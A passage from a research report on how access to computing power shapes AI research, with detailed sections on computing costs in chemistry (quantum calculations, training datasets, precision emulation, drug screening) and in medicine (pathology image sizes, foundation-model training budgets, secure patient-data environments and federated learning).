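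Some other findings on topics are less reliable because they concern the most extreme paper in each project. For example, the most exploratory paper contained more concepts that were new to the researcher, but the average paper did not. A project with more papers will usually have a more extreme one by chance, and the main analysis doesn't adjust for the number of papers.

More computing time had no clear effect on the quality of the journals that published the papers or on the average number of citations. The least-cited paper in each project received fewer citations, but this may be because there were more papers. Extra computing therefore seems to have produced more research of about the same influence.

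These results apply to researchers who had already won time on a national supercomputer and wanted more. Their most common fields were materials research and biophysics. A materials scientist who loses a fifth of their hours has to run fewer simulations, while an AI researcher with the same loss might fine-tune a smaller model and still publish. The study also can't show how a first GPU would affect the work of a researcher who has none.

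### Computing power and the influence of AI papers

Evidence specific to AI is much weaker. Hao and colleagues found a median of four GPUs per foundation-model paper, but the mean was 46 because a few very large projects raised it. They also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 of their papers.

The number of GPUs correlated only weakly with citations. The correlation was stronger when Hao and colleagues measured computing power in teraflops, which account for each chip's speed. But rich, well-known laboratories are also more likely to have fast chips, and other researchers may cite their papers more whatever hardware they use. The stronger correlation therefore doesn't show that better GPUs make research more influential.

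Hao and colleagues also conclude that more computing power makes a paper more likely to get into a leading conference, but their evidence is weak. Only one of the eight conferences, ICLR, releases its rejected papers. Those papers used fewer GPUs on average than the accepted ones, although the two distributions were very similar.

Missing information makes all of these results less certain. Hao and colleagues found the number of GPUs in only 16.5% of papers. The share of papers that report it is probably higher, because they used a language model to extract the numbers and it missed many of them. In the 312 papers from the survey, human readers found the number of GPUs in 172, while the language model found it in 116.

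Even when a paper gives the number of GPUs used, the figure may be too low. Hao and colleagues could compare the published figure with the author's answer for 140 papers. In 46% of cases the author had used more GPUs than the paper stated, and in 15% the author had used fewer. Some of the additional GPUs were used for experiments left out of the paper. The median of four GPUs is therefore based only on published figures, and a group that budgets for four may not be able to do all the work behind a typical paper.

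The survey doesn't cover the missing projects either, because it was open only to authors who had completed a paper and made it public. Gelles and colleagues' survey suggests that there are many such projects, since most AI researchers in it had at least sometimes revised their plans for lack of compute. Finding out how those changes affected the research would require following AI projects from the proposal stage, including the ones that never got GPUs.

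## Why chemistry depends on large computers

Chemists often have to calculate the data for training an AI model, whereas a historian training a model on old letters already has the letters. These calculations can take far more computing than the training itself, so AI adds to chemists' demand for high-performance computing before it saves any. This may be why chemists with a cluster nearby were more likely to start using AI, although chemists' long experience with clusters could also explain it.

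### From quantum calculations to simulations

Chemists begin with a quantum-chemical calculation of the energy of one arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. The usual method, density functional theory (DFT), derives the energy from the overall electron density instead of tracking every electron separately. Coupled cluster, a more accurate method, accounts in detail for how pairs and larger groups of electrons affect one another's motion.

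The computing time for DFT grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, as Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues (2025) note in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*. For the standard high-accuracy form of coupled cluster, it grows as the seventh power. Doubling the size of a molecule therefore multiplies the computing time by 2³ = 8 with DFT and by 2⁷ = 128 with coupled cluster. The table assumes that both methods need one minute for ten atoms, which understates the time coupled cluster takes relative to DFT.

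| Atoms | DFT | Coupled cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 20 | 8 minutes | 2 hours |
| 40 | 1 hour | 11 days |
| 80 | 8.5 hours | 4 years |

A computer ten times as fast would let a chemist handle molecules only about 2.2 times as large with DFT, or 1.4 times as large with coupled cluster, in the same time. Even so, a modest upgrade can make a project practical. In University of Manchester Research IT's *Research Computing Upgrade*, the computational chemist Shahbaz Ahmad describes new processors that cut run times on the campus cluster by up to 40%. Ahmad could then find the most stable shapes of molecules with over 300 atoms. Before the upgrade, some of these calculations had difficulty completing a single step.

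The next stage is to train a model that predicts energies and forces from the positions of the atoms. One DFT calculation on a 50-atom molecule provides one energy and 150 force components, three for each atom, as training data. The finished model needs much less computation than DFT because it adds up a contribution from each atom that depends only on the atoms nearby. The computation therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms (Hänseroth and Dreßler, *ILMlip*, 2026).

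Chemists then use the model for molecular dynamics, a simulation that repeatedly calculates the forces on the atoms and moves them a tiny distance. Each step typically covers about one femtosecond, so simulating one nanosecond takes about a million steps.

### What the training data cost

Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) is a public dataset that researchers at Meta produced with partners at universities and US national laboratories. It contains more than 140 million DFT calculations on about 83 million different molecular systems, with 2 to 350 atoms each, covering 83 elements. Earlier collections mostly held small, electrically neutral organic molecules. OMol25 also includes pieces of proteins and DNA, metal complexes, and battery electrolytes.

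The calculations took 6.6 billion core-hours on ordinary processors, or about 47 core-hours each. A single 168-core node like those at Leeds would take about 17 minutes per calculation and about 4,500 years for the whole dataset. At an assumed price of one cent per core-hour, the dataset would cost $66 million.

Meta ran nearly all of these calculations on its own servers when they would otherwise have been idle. It could take a server back at any moment for more urgent work, so the team had to deal with partly finished calculations. Few universities could do the same, because their clusters rarely have much idle time.

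Chemists want a model because simulating molecules with DFT takes so long. At 17 minutes a step, a one-nanosecond simulation of a 50-atom molecule would occupy the node for about 32 years. Chemists would use faster DFT settings for this, but the settings would have to be about a thousand times faster to cut the time to 12 days.

Smaller datasets might do nearly as well. *Atoms that Matter* (2026) finds that the largest materials datasets are 99% redundant and that the local surroundings of atoms can guide the choice of the other 1%. But when Levine and colleagues trained models on a random sample of about 4 million of their calculations, one small model's error in the binding energy between proteins and drug-like molecules rose from 3.4 to 5.6 kilocalories per mole. A careful selection should do better than a random one, but even 1% of OMol25 would have taken 66 million core-hours, or 45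 years on the same node.

### Training general-purpose models

In early 2025, training a general-purpose model of atomic forces took roughly 3,000 to 34,000 GPU-hours, according to *Optimizing Data Distribution and Kernel Performance for Efficient Training* (2025). University groups have since trained good models with much less computing. In *Training a Foundation Model for Materials on a Budget*, Koker, Kotak and Smidt (2025) at MIT argued that the usual computing requirements put the best methods out of reach for many groups, and trained a model called Nequix in 100 GPU-hours. In *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models on over 100 million structures in about 100 to 750 GPU-hours, partly because new software made training five to ten times as fast.

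The table adds figures from Hänseroth and Dreßler, *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (2026) and *An Ontology for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026).

| Model | GPU-hours | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| ILMlip, three sizes | 6.9 to 35 | H100 or B200 |
| Nequix | 100 | A100 |
| NequIP and Allegro | About 100 to 750 | H100 or H200 |
| Tuga-FF, first stage | 1,402 | 7 H100s |
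| MACE-MP-0 | 2,600 | 40 to 80 H100s |
| DPA-4.1-MAX-OAM-PFT | 3,600 | RTX PRO 6000 |
| PET-OAM-XL | Over 20,000 | H100 |

These hours come from different chips and probably leave out most experiments and failed runs. They are still small compared with those for language models. The base model of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 12 times as many GPU-hours to train as PET-OAM-XL. Companies also build large models of atomic forces, such as Meta's UMA-M, which has 1.4 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million for each prediction.

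More training does improve accuracy, but it takes much more computing time. Matbench Discovery, a standard benchmark, measures how accurately a model identifies which of about 250,000 hypothetical crystals are stable. Hänseroth and Dreßler's largest model scored 0.91 out of 1 after 35 GPU-hours of training, while the top-ranked model, DPA-4.1-MAX-OAM-PFT, scored 0.935 after 3,600. The gap was wider for heat conduction, where the top-ranked model's error was 0.08 and Hänseroth and Dreßler's was 0.22.

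Training takes far less computing than generating the data. *Are universal machine learning interatomic potentials (uMLIPs) a real alternative* (2026) roughly estimates that one H100 is equivalent to about 500 processor cores. At that rate, generating OMol25 took the equivalent of 13 million GPU-hours, more than 600 times the lower bound on the computing used to train PET-OAM-XL. The conclusion would hold even if the conversion were several times too high or too low for DFT. Counting only the GPUs used for training therefore misses most of the computing that AI in chemistry needs.

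### What a group can do with one GPU

Developers release many of these datasets and models, so a chemist can fine-tune a finished model. In *Fine-Tuning Unifies Foundational Machine-learned Interatomic Potential Architectures at ab initio Accuracy*, Hänseroth, Flötotto and colleagues (2025) did this on one A100 GPU with 2,000 calculations for a system of 512 atoms. One model took 2.2 hours to fine-tune and could then run a million simulation steps in about 25 hours. Another took 4.9 hours to fine-tune and could run the same number of steps in about 11 hours. For one solid acid, fine-tuning cut force errors by a factor of four to six in all five model families tested.

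Cheaper cards are also useful. *Benchmarking Universal Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Temperature-Dependent Elasticity* (2026) compared nine released models, and all of them could simulate 512 atoms on a single gaming card with 24 GB of memory. Larger systems take longer. In *Challenging Atomistic Foundation Models on Disordered Carbons* (2026), simulations of 1,728 carbon atoms took one to two days on an A100, while a different model took about ten hours on eight nodes of the British supercomputer ARCHER2.

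However, someone has to run the 2,000 calculations for fine-tuning. At OMol25's average of 47 core-hours each, they would occupy a 168-core node for just over three weeks, so a group with one GPU and no cluster may have more trouble producing the data than training the model. Many groups would use less demanding settings or need only a few hundred calculations.

Whether AI saves computing depends on the method it replaces. A learned model needs much less computing than density functional theory, but many chemists and materials scientists run simulations with classical potentials, which are simple formulas for the forces between atoms. *Are universal machine learning interatomic potentials (uMLIPs) a real alternative* found that learned models take 1,000 to 100,000 times as long to run as these formulas on a single processor core. A group that switches from formulas to a learned model gains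 accuracy but needs a much bigger machine for the same simulation.

This gap is shrinking. Hänseroth and Dreßler's small model ran 920 times as fast as MACE-OMAT-0, a widely used model, in a simulation of 10,000 copper atoms. The small model could simulate a nanosecond in under 15 minutes on one B200 GPU. MACE-OMAT-0 ran out of memory on the same chip at 50,000 atoms.

Released models also reproduce the errors in their training data. Hänseroth and Dreßler's models gave densities for molten alkali chlorides that were 11 to 18% too low, partly because the DFT method used to produce the data leaves out a weak attraction between atoms. More training on the same data can't fix this. In Levine and colleagues' tests, the lowest errors were 3.2 kilocalories per mole for adding or removing an electron and 5.7 for changing a molecule's spin state, while chemists usually aim for about 1. Chemists who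 study these properties may still have to run quantum calculations.

### Double precision and chip design

Quantum calculations usually need double precision (64-bit arithmetic) because chemists look for small differences between large energies. *A Precision Emulation Approach to the GPU Acceleration* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an energy of −2,894.19443 rydbergs (a unit of energy for atoms) per atom in an iron–nickel alloy. A difference of one kilocalorie per mole is only about 0.003 rydbergs. Near 2,894, standard 16-bit numbers come in steps of 2, which would hide that difference. In 32-bit arithmetic the steps are about 0.0002, which is fine for a single number, but rounding errors can build up over billions of operations or become serious when the program subtracts two nearly equal numbers.

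AI models tolerate much lower precision. *Atoms that Matter* reports no significant loss in performance from training with 32-bit instead of 64-bit numbers. Kavanagh and colleagues used even lower precision for parts of the training, but not when running the models, where it added noise and slowed convergence.

*DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) explains that chip makers have responded to demand for AI by giving more of each chip to low-precision arithmetic. The peak 64-bit speeds in the table come from *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026), except the gaming card's, which comes from *GPU acceleration of the numerical-atomic-orbital DFT code OpenMX with GEMMul8* (Kawai, Ozaki and Ōno, 2026).

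| Chip | Trillion 64-bit operations a second |
|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 78.6 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 40 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 33 |
| AMD MI455X | 5 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 1.3 |
| NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 (gaming card) | 0.88 |

The B300 is more than twice as fast as the B200 in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic but about 30 times slower in 64-bit arithmetic, where it is only slightly faster than a gaming card. Liu and colleagues, who work at supercomputing centres in Texas and Pittsburgh, say academic centres now have to balance hardware for AI against hardware for conventional simulation.

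Software can get around part of the problem by emulating double precision, which means building an accurate result from many low-precision ones. A leading method, Ozaki scheme II, turns the numbers into integers and works with their remainders. Suppose we want 17 × 23 but can multiply only single-digit numbers. We divide both by 7, 8 and 9, keep the remainders, and multiply those:

| Divide by | Remainders of 17 and 23 | Remainder of the product |
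|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 and 2 | 6 |
| 8 | 1 and 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 8 and 5 | 4 |

The only whole number below 7 × 8 × 9 = 504 that leaves the remainders 6, 7 and 4 is 391, which is the right answer. The real method does this for entire matrices with 8-bit numbers. It needs about 15 or 16 divisors for full accuracy, so it replaces one large multiplication with that many 8-bit ones, plus the work of splitting and recombining. This is worthwhile only if the chip is much faster at low precision.

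Kawai and colleagues added this method to OpenMX, a DFT program. A calculation on 384 silicon atoms ran 1.8 times as fast overall on the gaming card, and results for a similar system were practically identical. The H100 gained little because it already has fast 64-bit units. Liu and colleagues used emulation in their DFT program without changing its code, and the main step ran about 1.7 times as fast on a newer NVIDIA chip. Leaving the code unchanged matters because few research groups have the time to rewrite old software for GPUs.

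Researchers disagree about how far emulation can replace 64-bit hardware. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) argues that scientific programs dominated by matrix operations don't need such hardware. Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate that emulation suits less than 10% of high-performance computing, since only one of the 11 programs they examined spends most of its time on large matrix multiplications. Emulation can also triple the memory a calculation needs, and it is slow for small problems. On a B200, it was about twice as fast as ordinary 64-bit arithmetic for matrices with 4,096 rows but less than a third as fast for matrices with 1,024.

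The 10% figure probably doesn't apply to quantum chemistry. None of the 11 programs does DFT, and the only molecular simulation program uses classical potentials. But in Liu and colleagues' program, matrix operations often take over 80% of the running time. Świrydowicz and colleagues also work for AMD, which plans to sell a new chip with strong 64-bit performance. On the other side, NVIDIA staff co-wrote *Mixed-precision ab initio tensor network state methods adapted for NVIDIA Blackwell technology* (2025), which reports that emulation can give accurate results in demanding quantum-chemical calculations.

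Chemists can also limit double precision to the steps that need it. *Analytic Gradients and Nonadiabatic Couplings for Device-Resident DMRG-QD-NEVPT2 Through Conical Intersections* (2026) describes a program for consumer GPUs that runs mostly in 32-bit arithmetic and uses 64-bit for a few sensitive steps. But identifying those steps takes expertise in both chemistry and computing. Ordinary processors, which produced all of OMol25, avoid the problem because they still handle double precision well.

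### Screening drug candidates

Drug researchers also generate training data by calculation, often starting with docking, in which a program fits a molecule into a pocket on a protein and scores the fit. Docking takes only about a second per molecule on one core, but the libraries of molecules are very large. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* cites a screen of 138 million molecules that took about 44,000 core-hours. At that rate, a library of 3.5 billion would take about 1.1 million core-hours, or nine months on a 168-core node.

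*Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens* (Luttens, Cabeza de Vaca and colleagues, 2025) describes how to screen a library of that size with less than a thousandth of the computing needed to dock every molecule. The researchers docked 1 million molecules, used the scores to train a model that predicts which others will score well, and then docked only the most promising ones. This soon saves far more computing than it takes to produce the training data. In an earlier test on about 234 million molecules, docking roughly a tenth of the library was enough to find nearly 90% of the top scorers. The model, a fairly simple classifier, performed at least as well as larger neural networks and used the least computing.

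Models that learn from laboratory measurements don't need calculated data. *TopU-LBVS* (2026) tested ten such methods on 93 drug targets, using single GPUs on a university cluster. The slowest method took 15 to 90 minutes per target, and the simplest took under a minute. The whole comparison still took 2,000 to 3,000 GPU-hours because it involved more than 5,000 runs.

Docking scores are crude, so researchers use molecular dynamics to estimate more carefully how strongly the best candidates bind. AI could greatly reduce the computation this requires if it were accurate enough. *Boltz-2* claims that its model of the same name approaches the accuracy of the best simulations with a fraction of the computation.

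Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery*, tested Boltz-2 on 38,482 compounds against two proteins. Boltz-2 took about 75 seconds per compound on one GPU, or roughly 800 GPU-hours in total. For the top 100 compounds for each protein, they ran detailed simulations on Frontier, with 25 runs per compound. These took up to 47 GPU-hours per compound, about 2,000 times as much GPU time as Boltz-2, though on different chips.

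The two methods agreed only weakly to moderately across all the compounds, and not significantly among the top 100, though we would expect weaker agreement there because their Boltz-2 scores were all similarly high. Wan and colleagues conclude that researchers still need physics-based simulations to check the AI's results. That is sensible advice, but these comparisons don't show which method was wrong, and members of the team developed the simulation method. Until laboratory tests show which method is right, a drug group that wants both speed and confidence will need a large computer as well as the model.

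### Whether this explains the chemistry finding

Bianchini and colleagues' study counted computing clusters whether or not they had GPUs. That is a flaw for most AI research, but a cluster of ordinary processors is what chemists need to calculate training data with DFT. The study may therefore have measured useful access better in chemistry than in other fields, which would make the effect of access easier to detect there.

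But this explanation again fits poorly with the negative estimate for materials science, where researchers also rely on DFT. Many chemists could also have started with small models and laboratory measurements, which need neither DFT nor a cluster. The study doesn't show how many of the first AI papers in chemistry used calculated data, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

Chemists' experience with computing may matter as much as the machines. In Apon and colleagues' data from 2005–06, before deep learning became widespread, chemistry departments at universities with supercomputers stood out for their research output. A chemist who had run simulations for years would already have an account on the cluster, know how to submit jobs, and have colleagues who could help when one failed. Old calculations could also serve as training data. A university that bought the same cluster for a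 department with no tradition of simulation might get much less AI research from it.

Chemists' earlier papers could help separate the two explanations. If a nearby cluster predicts first use of AI only among chemists who had already published simulations, experience is probably essential. If it also predicts first use among chemists who had never run a simulation, the machine itself, or help from its staff, is more likely to matter.

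Free data and models have probably weakened the link since 2020, when the study's data end. A chemist can now download a general-purpose model, fine-tune it in an afternoon and publish a first AI paper without a local cluster. Larger projects may still need a cluster, so having one could now matter more for continuing AI research than for starting it. Repeating the analysis with papers from 2021 onwards would test this.

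The benefit also depends on which molecules the free datasets cover. OMol25 has no radioactive elements heavier than bismuth and relatively few compounds of the lanthanides, a group of metals used in magnets and lasers. Levine and colleagues think that models trained on it may still work for some of the compounds with little coverage. Chemists who study uranium, however, will have to find other data or calculate their own.

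## Computing needs in medicine and the limits set by patient data

Medical researchers, unlike many chemists, rarely have to compute their training data, because hospitals produce scans, tissue slides and patient records every day. But the images can be hundreds of times larger than an ordinary photograph, and privacy rules often restrict where researchers may process them. A medical group can therefore have plenty of time on a national supercomputer and still be unable to use it for its own patients' data.

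### How large the images are

Pathologists diagnose many diseases from thin slices of tissue on glass slides, which hospitals increasingly scan. At a common setting, each pixel covers 0.25 micrometres, so a piece of tissue 2.5 cm square becomes an image of 100,000 by 100,000 pixels. With one byte for each of three colours, its size before compression is

100,000 × 100,000 × 3 bytes = 30 GB

Most models can't process a slide image of 100,000 by 100,000 pixels at once, so researchers cut it into tiles. At 256 by 256 pixels per tile, each slide yields about 150,000 tiles.

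In *OpenMidnight*, Grandhi, Chihoub and colleagues (2026) trained a pathology model on about 12,000 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public American collection. The set would take up 360 terabytes and contain 1.8 billion tiles if every slide were as large as the example, but the real files are much smaller because they are compressed and many slides hold less tissue. *Nanopath* (2026), a project for quick experiments with small pathology models, reports that 11,368 slides from the same collection take up about 13 terabytes, or 1.1 GB each. At that size, the 5.5 million slides used to build Atlas2, a model described in *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors* (2026), would need about 6,000 terabytes.

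Compression saves storage but doesn't reduce the number of tiles. Training OpenMidnight on 52.8 million tiles took 320 GPU-hours on H100s, or about 165,000 tiles per GPU-hour. At that speed, one pass through 1.8 billion tiles would take 11,000 GPU-hours, or nearly two months on eight GPUs. Grandhi and colleagues avoided this by sampling about 25 million tiles, roughly 2,000 per slide, and rejecting those with little tissue. Researchers can also halve the magnification, which cuts the number of tiles to a quarter. At the lower magnification, the largest slide in one benchmark used by *GigaPath-Flash and GigaTIME-Flash* (2026) produced 31,469 tiles.

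Tiles also cause storage problems. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* notes that HPC systems usually handle large files read from start to finish better than the millions of tiny files common in AI. *Nanopath* avoids this by packing 4 million tiles into 200 files that total 120 GB, under 1% of the size of the original slides. A small model can then train on up to a million tiles in about an hour on one H100. But someone first had to download and process the original 13 terabytes of slides, and a hospital that wants to use its own slides has to do that work itself.

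Other medical data are smaller. For *Merlin*, Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 15,331 abdominal CT scans, which are stacks of X-ray images through the body. The scans contained about 6.4 million images, or roughly 3.3 terabytes at the usual 512 by 512 pixels and two bytes per pixel. The radiologists' reports on those scans came to 6 million tokens, which would fit in a few dozen megabytes. Text records require large-scale computing only when a project covers millions of patients.

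A chest X-ray is a fairly small image, and a model that sorts X-rays by diagnosis can be small too. *When are radiology reports useful for training medical image classifiers?* (2025) used one NVIDIA T4, an older card with 16 GB of memory, for most of its experiments. No run took more than eight hours, and most took less than four. But testing four training methods on six models, with five repetitions each, required 120 runs and up to 960 hours of computing.

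### What recent foundation models needed

Foundation models for medical images need more computing than these classifiers, but the amount varies greatly. The table includes two other models. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) describes Neuro-VL, and *A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation* (2026) describes HoloCT, which used public CT datasets.

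| Model | What it interprets | GPUs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin | Abdominal CT scans | 1 A6000 | 160 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | Tissue slides | 8 H100s | 320 |
| Neuro-VL | Brain scans | 8 RTX PRO 6000s in the final stage | 2,600 |
| HoloCT-8B | CT scans | 16 H100s | 4,500 |
| Midnight | Tissue slides | 32 H100s | 10,750 |

Grandhi and colleagues set out to reproduce Midnight, a pathology model. Their version used about 1/34 of the GPU time, at an estimated cost of $800, and ranked fourth of 14 models on a set of pathology benchmarks, one place ahead of Midnight. Two of the three models above it were trained on private collections of 350,000 and 3.1 million slides. Their version also beat GigaPath, which was trained on 171,000 private slides.

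The $800 covers only the final training run, not slide preparation, earlier experiments, or the training of DINOv2, a general image model from Meta that served as the starting point. Starting from DINOv2 made little difference in an earlier version of OpenMidnight, which scored 0.80 on a different benchmark with it and 0.78 when training started from random numbers. Using only a quarter of the slides lowered the score by 0.008. Groups working on common pathology tasks therefore don't seem to need millions of slides or a company's budget.

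Some medical schools have large computers. In *Domain-Specific Foundation Model Improves AI-Based Analysis of Neuropathology*, Verma, Kandoi and colleagues (2025) used 24 H100 GPUs to train NeuroFM on about a billion tiles from 585,657 slides. The team was led from the medical school at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, and all its members worked at hospitals, medical schools or universities. About 80% of the tiles showed brain tissue, which is scarce in most pathology collections.

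NeuroFM had the best average rank on 59 brain-related tasks, but by a small margin. Compared with the best competing model for each task, it did better on 12, tied on 25 and did worse on 22. Some of its clearest advantages were in recognising types of dementia on slides from a Mount Sinai brain bank. Mount Sinai also supplied most of the training slides, although from different patients, so other hospitals may see less benefit.

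Merlin is the better example for a hospital with little equipment. Blankemeier and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, trained it in about a week on one workstation graphics card. They say the universities and hospitals that hold the data often lack the computing needed for large scans, and they present Merlin as something a health system could copy.

Like Merlin, many radiology models use one GPU. *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology*, a review by Vergara-Richart, Rafael-Palou and colleagues (2026), covers 67 models. Of the 54 whose developers reported their hardware, 21 used one GPU and 33 used several, typically two to eight but as many as 64. One of the single-GPU models was trained on 2.2 million ultrasound images. The review includes only journal articles, so it leaves out abandoned projects as well as conference papers and preprints, where companies publish much of their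 largest work.

A project with more data can still need more than one GPU. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) continued the training of two released chest X-ray models on 32 H100s. A run took 20 minutes (about 11 GPU-hours) with 30,000 images and 41 hours (about 1,300 GPU-hours) with 3.5 million.

In health records, extra computing is most useful to whoever holds the most data. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) trained models of many sizes and estimated how best to divide a given amount of compute, C, between a larger model and more records:

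best model size ∝ C^0.34
best number of training tokens ∝ C^0.69

With ten times the compute, the best model is only about 2.2 times as large but needs about 4.9 times as many tokens. A hospital that has already used all its records therefore can't make full use of a bigger machine without access to other hospitals' records.

### Why researchers can't always take the data to a computer

Anyone can copy public slides to a rented GPU, but most patient data must stay under the control of the organisation that looks after them. In Britain, researchers increasingly work in secure research environments, also known as trusted research environments, secure data environments or safe havens. *Trust and the Goldacre Review* compares them to a reference library. Approved researchers log in to a virtual desktop to analyse the data. They can't remove any individual's records, and they can take out results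 only after the data's custodians approve them.

Researchers used to receive a copy of the data. Denholm (2025), in *The rise of new English Secure Data Environments*, says that the National Health Service (NHS) will no longer share data this way when patients haven't consented. A researcher with 100,000 GPU-hours on a national machine therefore can't use them on such patients' records unless the machine has a secure section that the data's custodians accept.

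Getting access to a trusted research environment takes several steps. *A large dataset of brain imaging linked to health systems data* describes a national collection of Scottish brain scans. The researchers needed permission from a research ethics committee and from a panel that weighs public benefit against privacy, and then had to do all processing inside Scotland's national safe haven. In general, the custodian must also extract the records, link those that belong to the same person, remove names and load everything into the environment. Welpton (2025), in *Trusted Research Environment Survey 2024*, reports that many researchers believe access takes more than a year. This is their impression rather than a measured time, and Welpton recommends that environments publish actual access times.

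Trained AI models are harder to check before they leave a secure data environment than ordinary statistics are. A table of averages is easy to inspect, but a trained model has millions of parameters, some of which may retain details of individual patients. Researchers may therefore have to leave a model inside the environment until someone has worked out whether it is safe to release.

The computers inside these environments have often been small. For *We'll have to see how it works*, Henkin, Remfry and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people in British projects on AI and long-term illness in early 2023. One data scientist said a national safe haven had just bought two GPUs, to be shared with about 50 other projects. The scientist's team alone could have used four. Staff also had to approve and install any new software. The team was "seriously stuck in terms of deep learning". This is one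 person's account, but it shows how a project with data, money and skilled staff can still lack compute.

Provision has improved since then. *Understanding the TRE landscape* (2025), from DARE UK, a national programme for research on sensitive data, reports that 70% of British trusted research environments (TREs) offered GPUs or other AI computing in 2025, up from under half in 2023. More than half offered high-performance computing. The survey received 62 responses from across the United Kingdom.

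In *NHS Secure Data Environments, University Compute Infrastructure, and the UK's International Competitiveness*, Hetherington and Abubakar (2026) say that most of the NHS's regional secure data environments lack the GPUs and high-performance computing that AI research needs. Where these exist, they usually come bundled with commercial cloud services at four to ten times the price of university-owned equipment, so work that costs £5,000 on a university's machine would cost £20,000 to £50,000. University College London published the briefing, and universities would benefit if the NHS used their machines instead.

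The two accounts are compatible, because only 11 of DARE UK's 62 responses came from NHS England's environments. The 70% figure also does not measure how many GPUs each environment has, so the safe haven with two GPUs for more than 50 projects would presumably count as offering them.

Researchers can use large computers to analyse patient data even under strict privacy rules. *Protocol for the PROSECCA study* describes a Scottish project to predict the results of radiotherapy, for which Edinburgh's supercomputing centre built a secure environment with access to its large machines. This arrangement depends on a supercomputing centre that can meet the security requirements and data custodians who trust it.

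### Training a model without moving the data

Federated learning lets several hospitals train one model together while each keeps its patients' data. A central server sends every hospital the same model. Each hospital trains it for a while on its own data and returns only the changed parameters. The server averages them, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more patients, and sends out the new version. With two hospitals, the average for each parameter is

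new value = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂) ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

where n is a hospital's number of patients and w is the value it returned. If a hospital with 9,000 patients returns 0.50 and one with 1,000 returns 0.70, the new value is 0.52. The process repeats for many rounds.

*Privacy-by-Design Environments for Large-Scale Health Research and Federated Learning from Data* (Zhang and Kamel Boulos, 2022) describes secure environments as a foundation for federated learning. It also discusses the "personal health train", a system for analysing data held by different institutions that is more common in mainland Europe. Federated learning already works on a large scale, as one of the models in Vergara-Richart and colleagues' review used it on about a million ultrasound images.

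Federated learning solves part of the data problem but makes local compute more important, because every hospital needs a machine that can train the model. Exchanging the parameters uses fairly little bandwidth. A model the size of NeuroFM, with 304 million parameters at four bytes each, is about 1.2 GB, so sending it to and from ten hospitals over 100 rounds would transfer about 2.4 TB.

When hospitals train a model together, one slow hospital can delay the rest. Suppose nine hospitals finish each round in an hour and the tenth, with an older GPU, takes ten hours. If the server waits for everyone, 100 rounds take six weeks instead of four days. If it goes ahead without the slow hospital, the model learns less from that hospital's patients, who may well be poorer or more rural than the rest.

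Hospitals that train a model together have to agree on how to record and label their data, and differences between their patients can make training less stable. The model parameters they send back can reveal information about patients. The usual protections, such as adding random noise or encrypting the updates, reduce accuracy or require more computing.

DARE UK is funding tests of related tools, including one that lets researchers send a job from one environment to run in others and another that partly automates the checks on trained models. These tools could save researchers from repeating work in each environment, but a job sent to an environment without GPUs will still run slowly.

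### Shortages in hospitals and in poorer countries

Few studies count the GPUs in hospitals directly, so most evidence of a shortage is indirect. In a survey of clinicians, *The collaborations among healthcare systems, research institutions, and industry on artificial intelligence* found that 72% of hospitals had no department for AI research and 79% had no engineers working on it. Many clinicians didn't know what their hospital had, so the exact percentages are doubtful. A hospital without engineers would get little from a new GPU server, because nobody could run it.

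Reviews of medical imaging agree that GPUs are hard to get but suggest that sharing can help. *Generative AI and Foundation Models in Medical Image* (2026) says that researchers can use university supercomputers and that support programmes sometimes reduce the fees to almost nothing. *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (2026) recommends partnerships between universities, hospitals and companies, and shared ventures such as Empire AI. These arrangements suit public data and data that a hospital is allowed to send out. A shared machine must meet the hospital's security rules before it can be used for other data.

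Poorer countries often lack the medical images needed to train AI models, as well as the computers. *A perspective on AI implementation in medical imaging in LMICs* (low- and middle-income countries) reports that sub-Saharan Africa had only 0.3 MRI scanners per million people in 2021 and that 11 of its countries had none. Weak internet connections and power cuts also make cloud services impractical in many places, so even a grant of cloud computing may be of little use.

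Research on electrocardiograms (ECGs) suggests that computing power isn't always the main obstacle. *Assessing Africa's position in the development of AI-enabled ECG devices* finds almost no African institutions among the field's main contributors and names limited research infrastructure as a major reason. But a standard ten-second ECG is only about 120 kilobytes, and one GPU can train a small model on many thousands of them. For African institutions, the lack of money, trained staff and digital records probably matters more than limited computing power.

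*Research on artificial intelligence, machine and deep learning in medicine* finds that richer countries and those better prepared for AI publish more medical AI research overall. It also finds that Pakistan, Egypt, Bangladesh and Ethiopia publish a good deal despite limited means. These correlations between countries can't separate the effect of computing access from the effects of other resources that richer countries can afford.

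### Starting with AI and continuing with it

Bianchini and colleagues found that, in medicine, having a computing cluster nearby predicted continued use of AI but not first use. This could be because a first paper can use a small or borrowed model, while a longer research programme may outgrow a workstation.

Recent projects show that a first paper may need little computing. *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors* used four pretrained models to find similar cases among 974 slides, without any retraining. *Single GPU Task Adaptation of Pathology Foundation Models for Whole Slide Image* (2025) shows that researchers can also adapt such models on one GPU.

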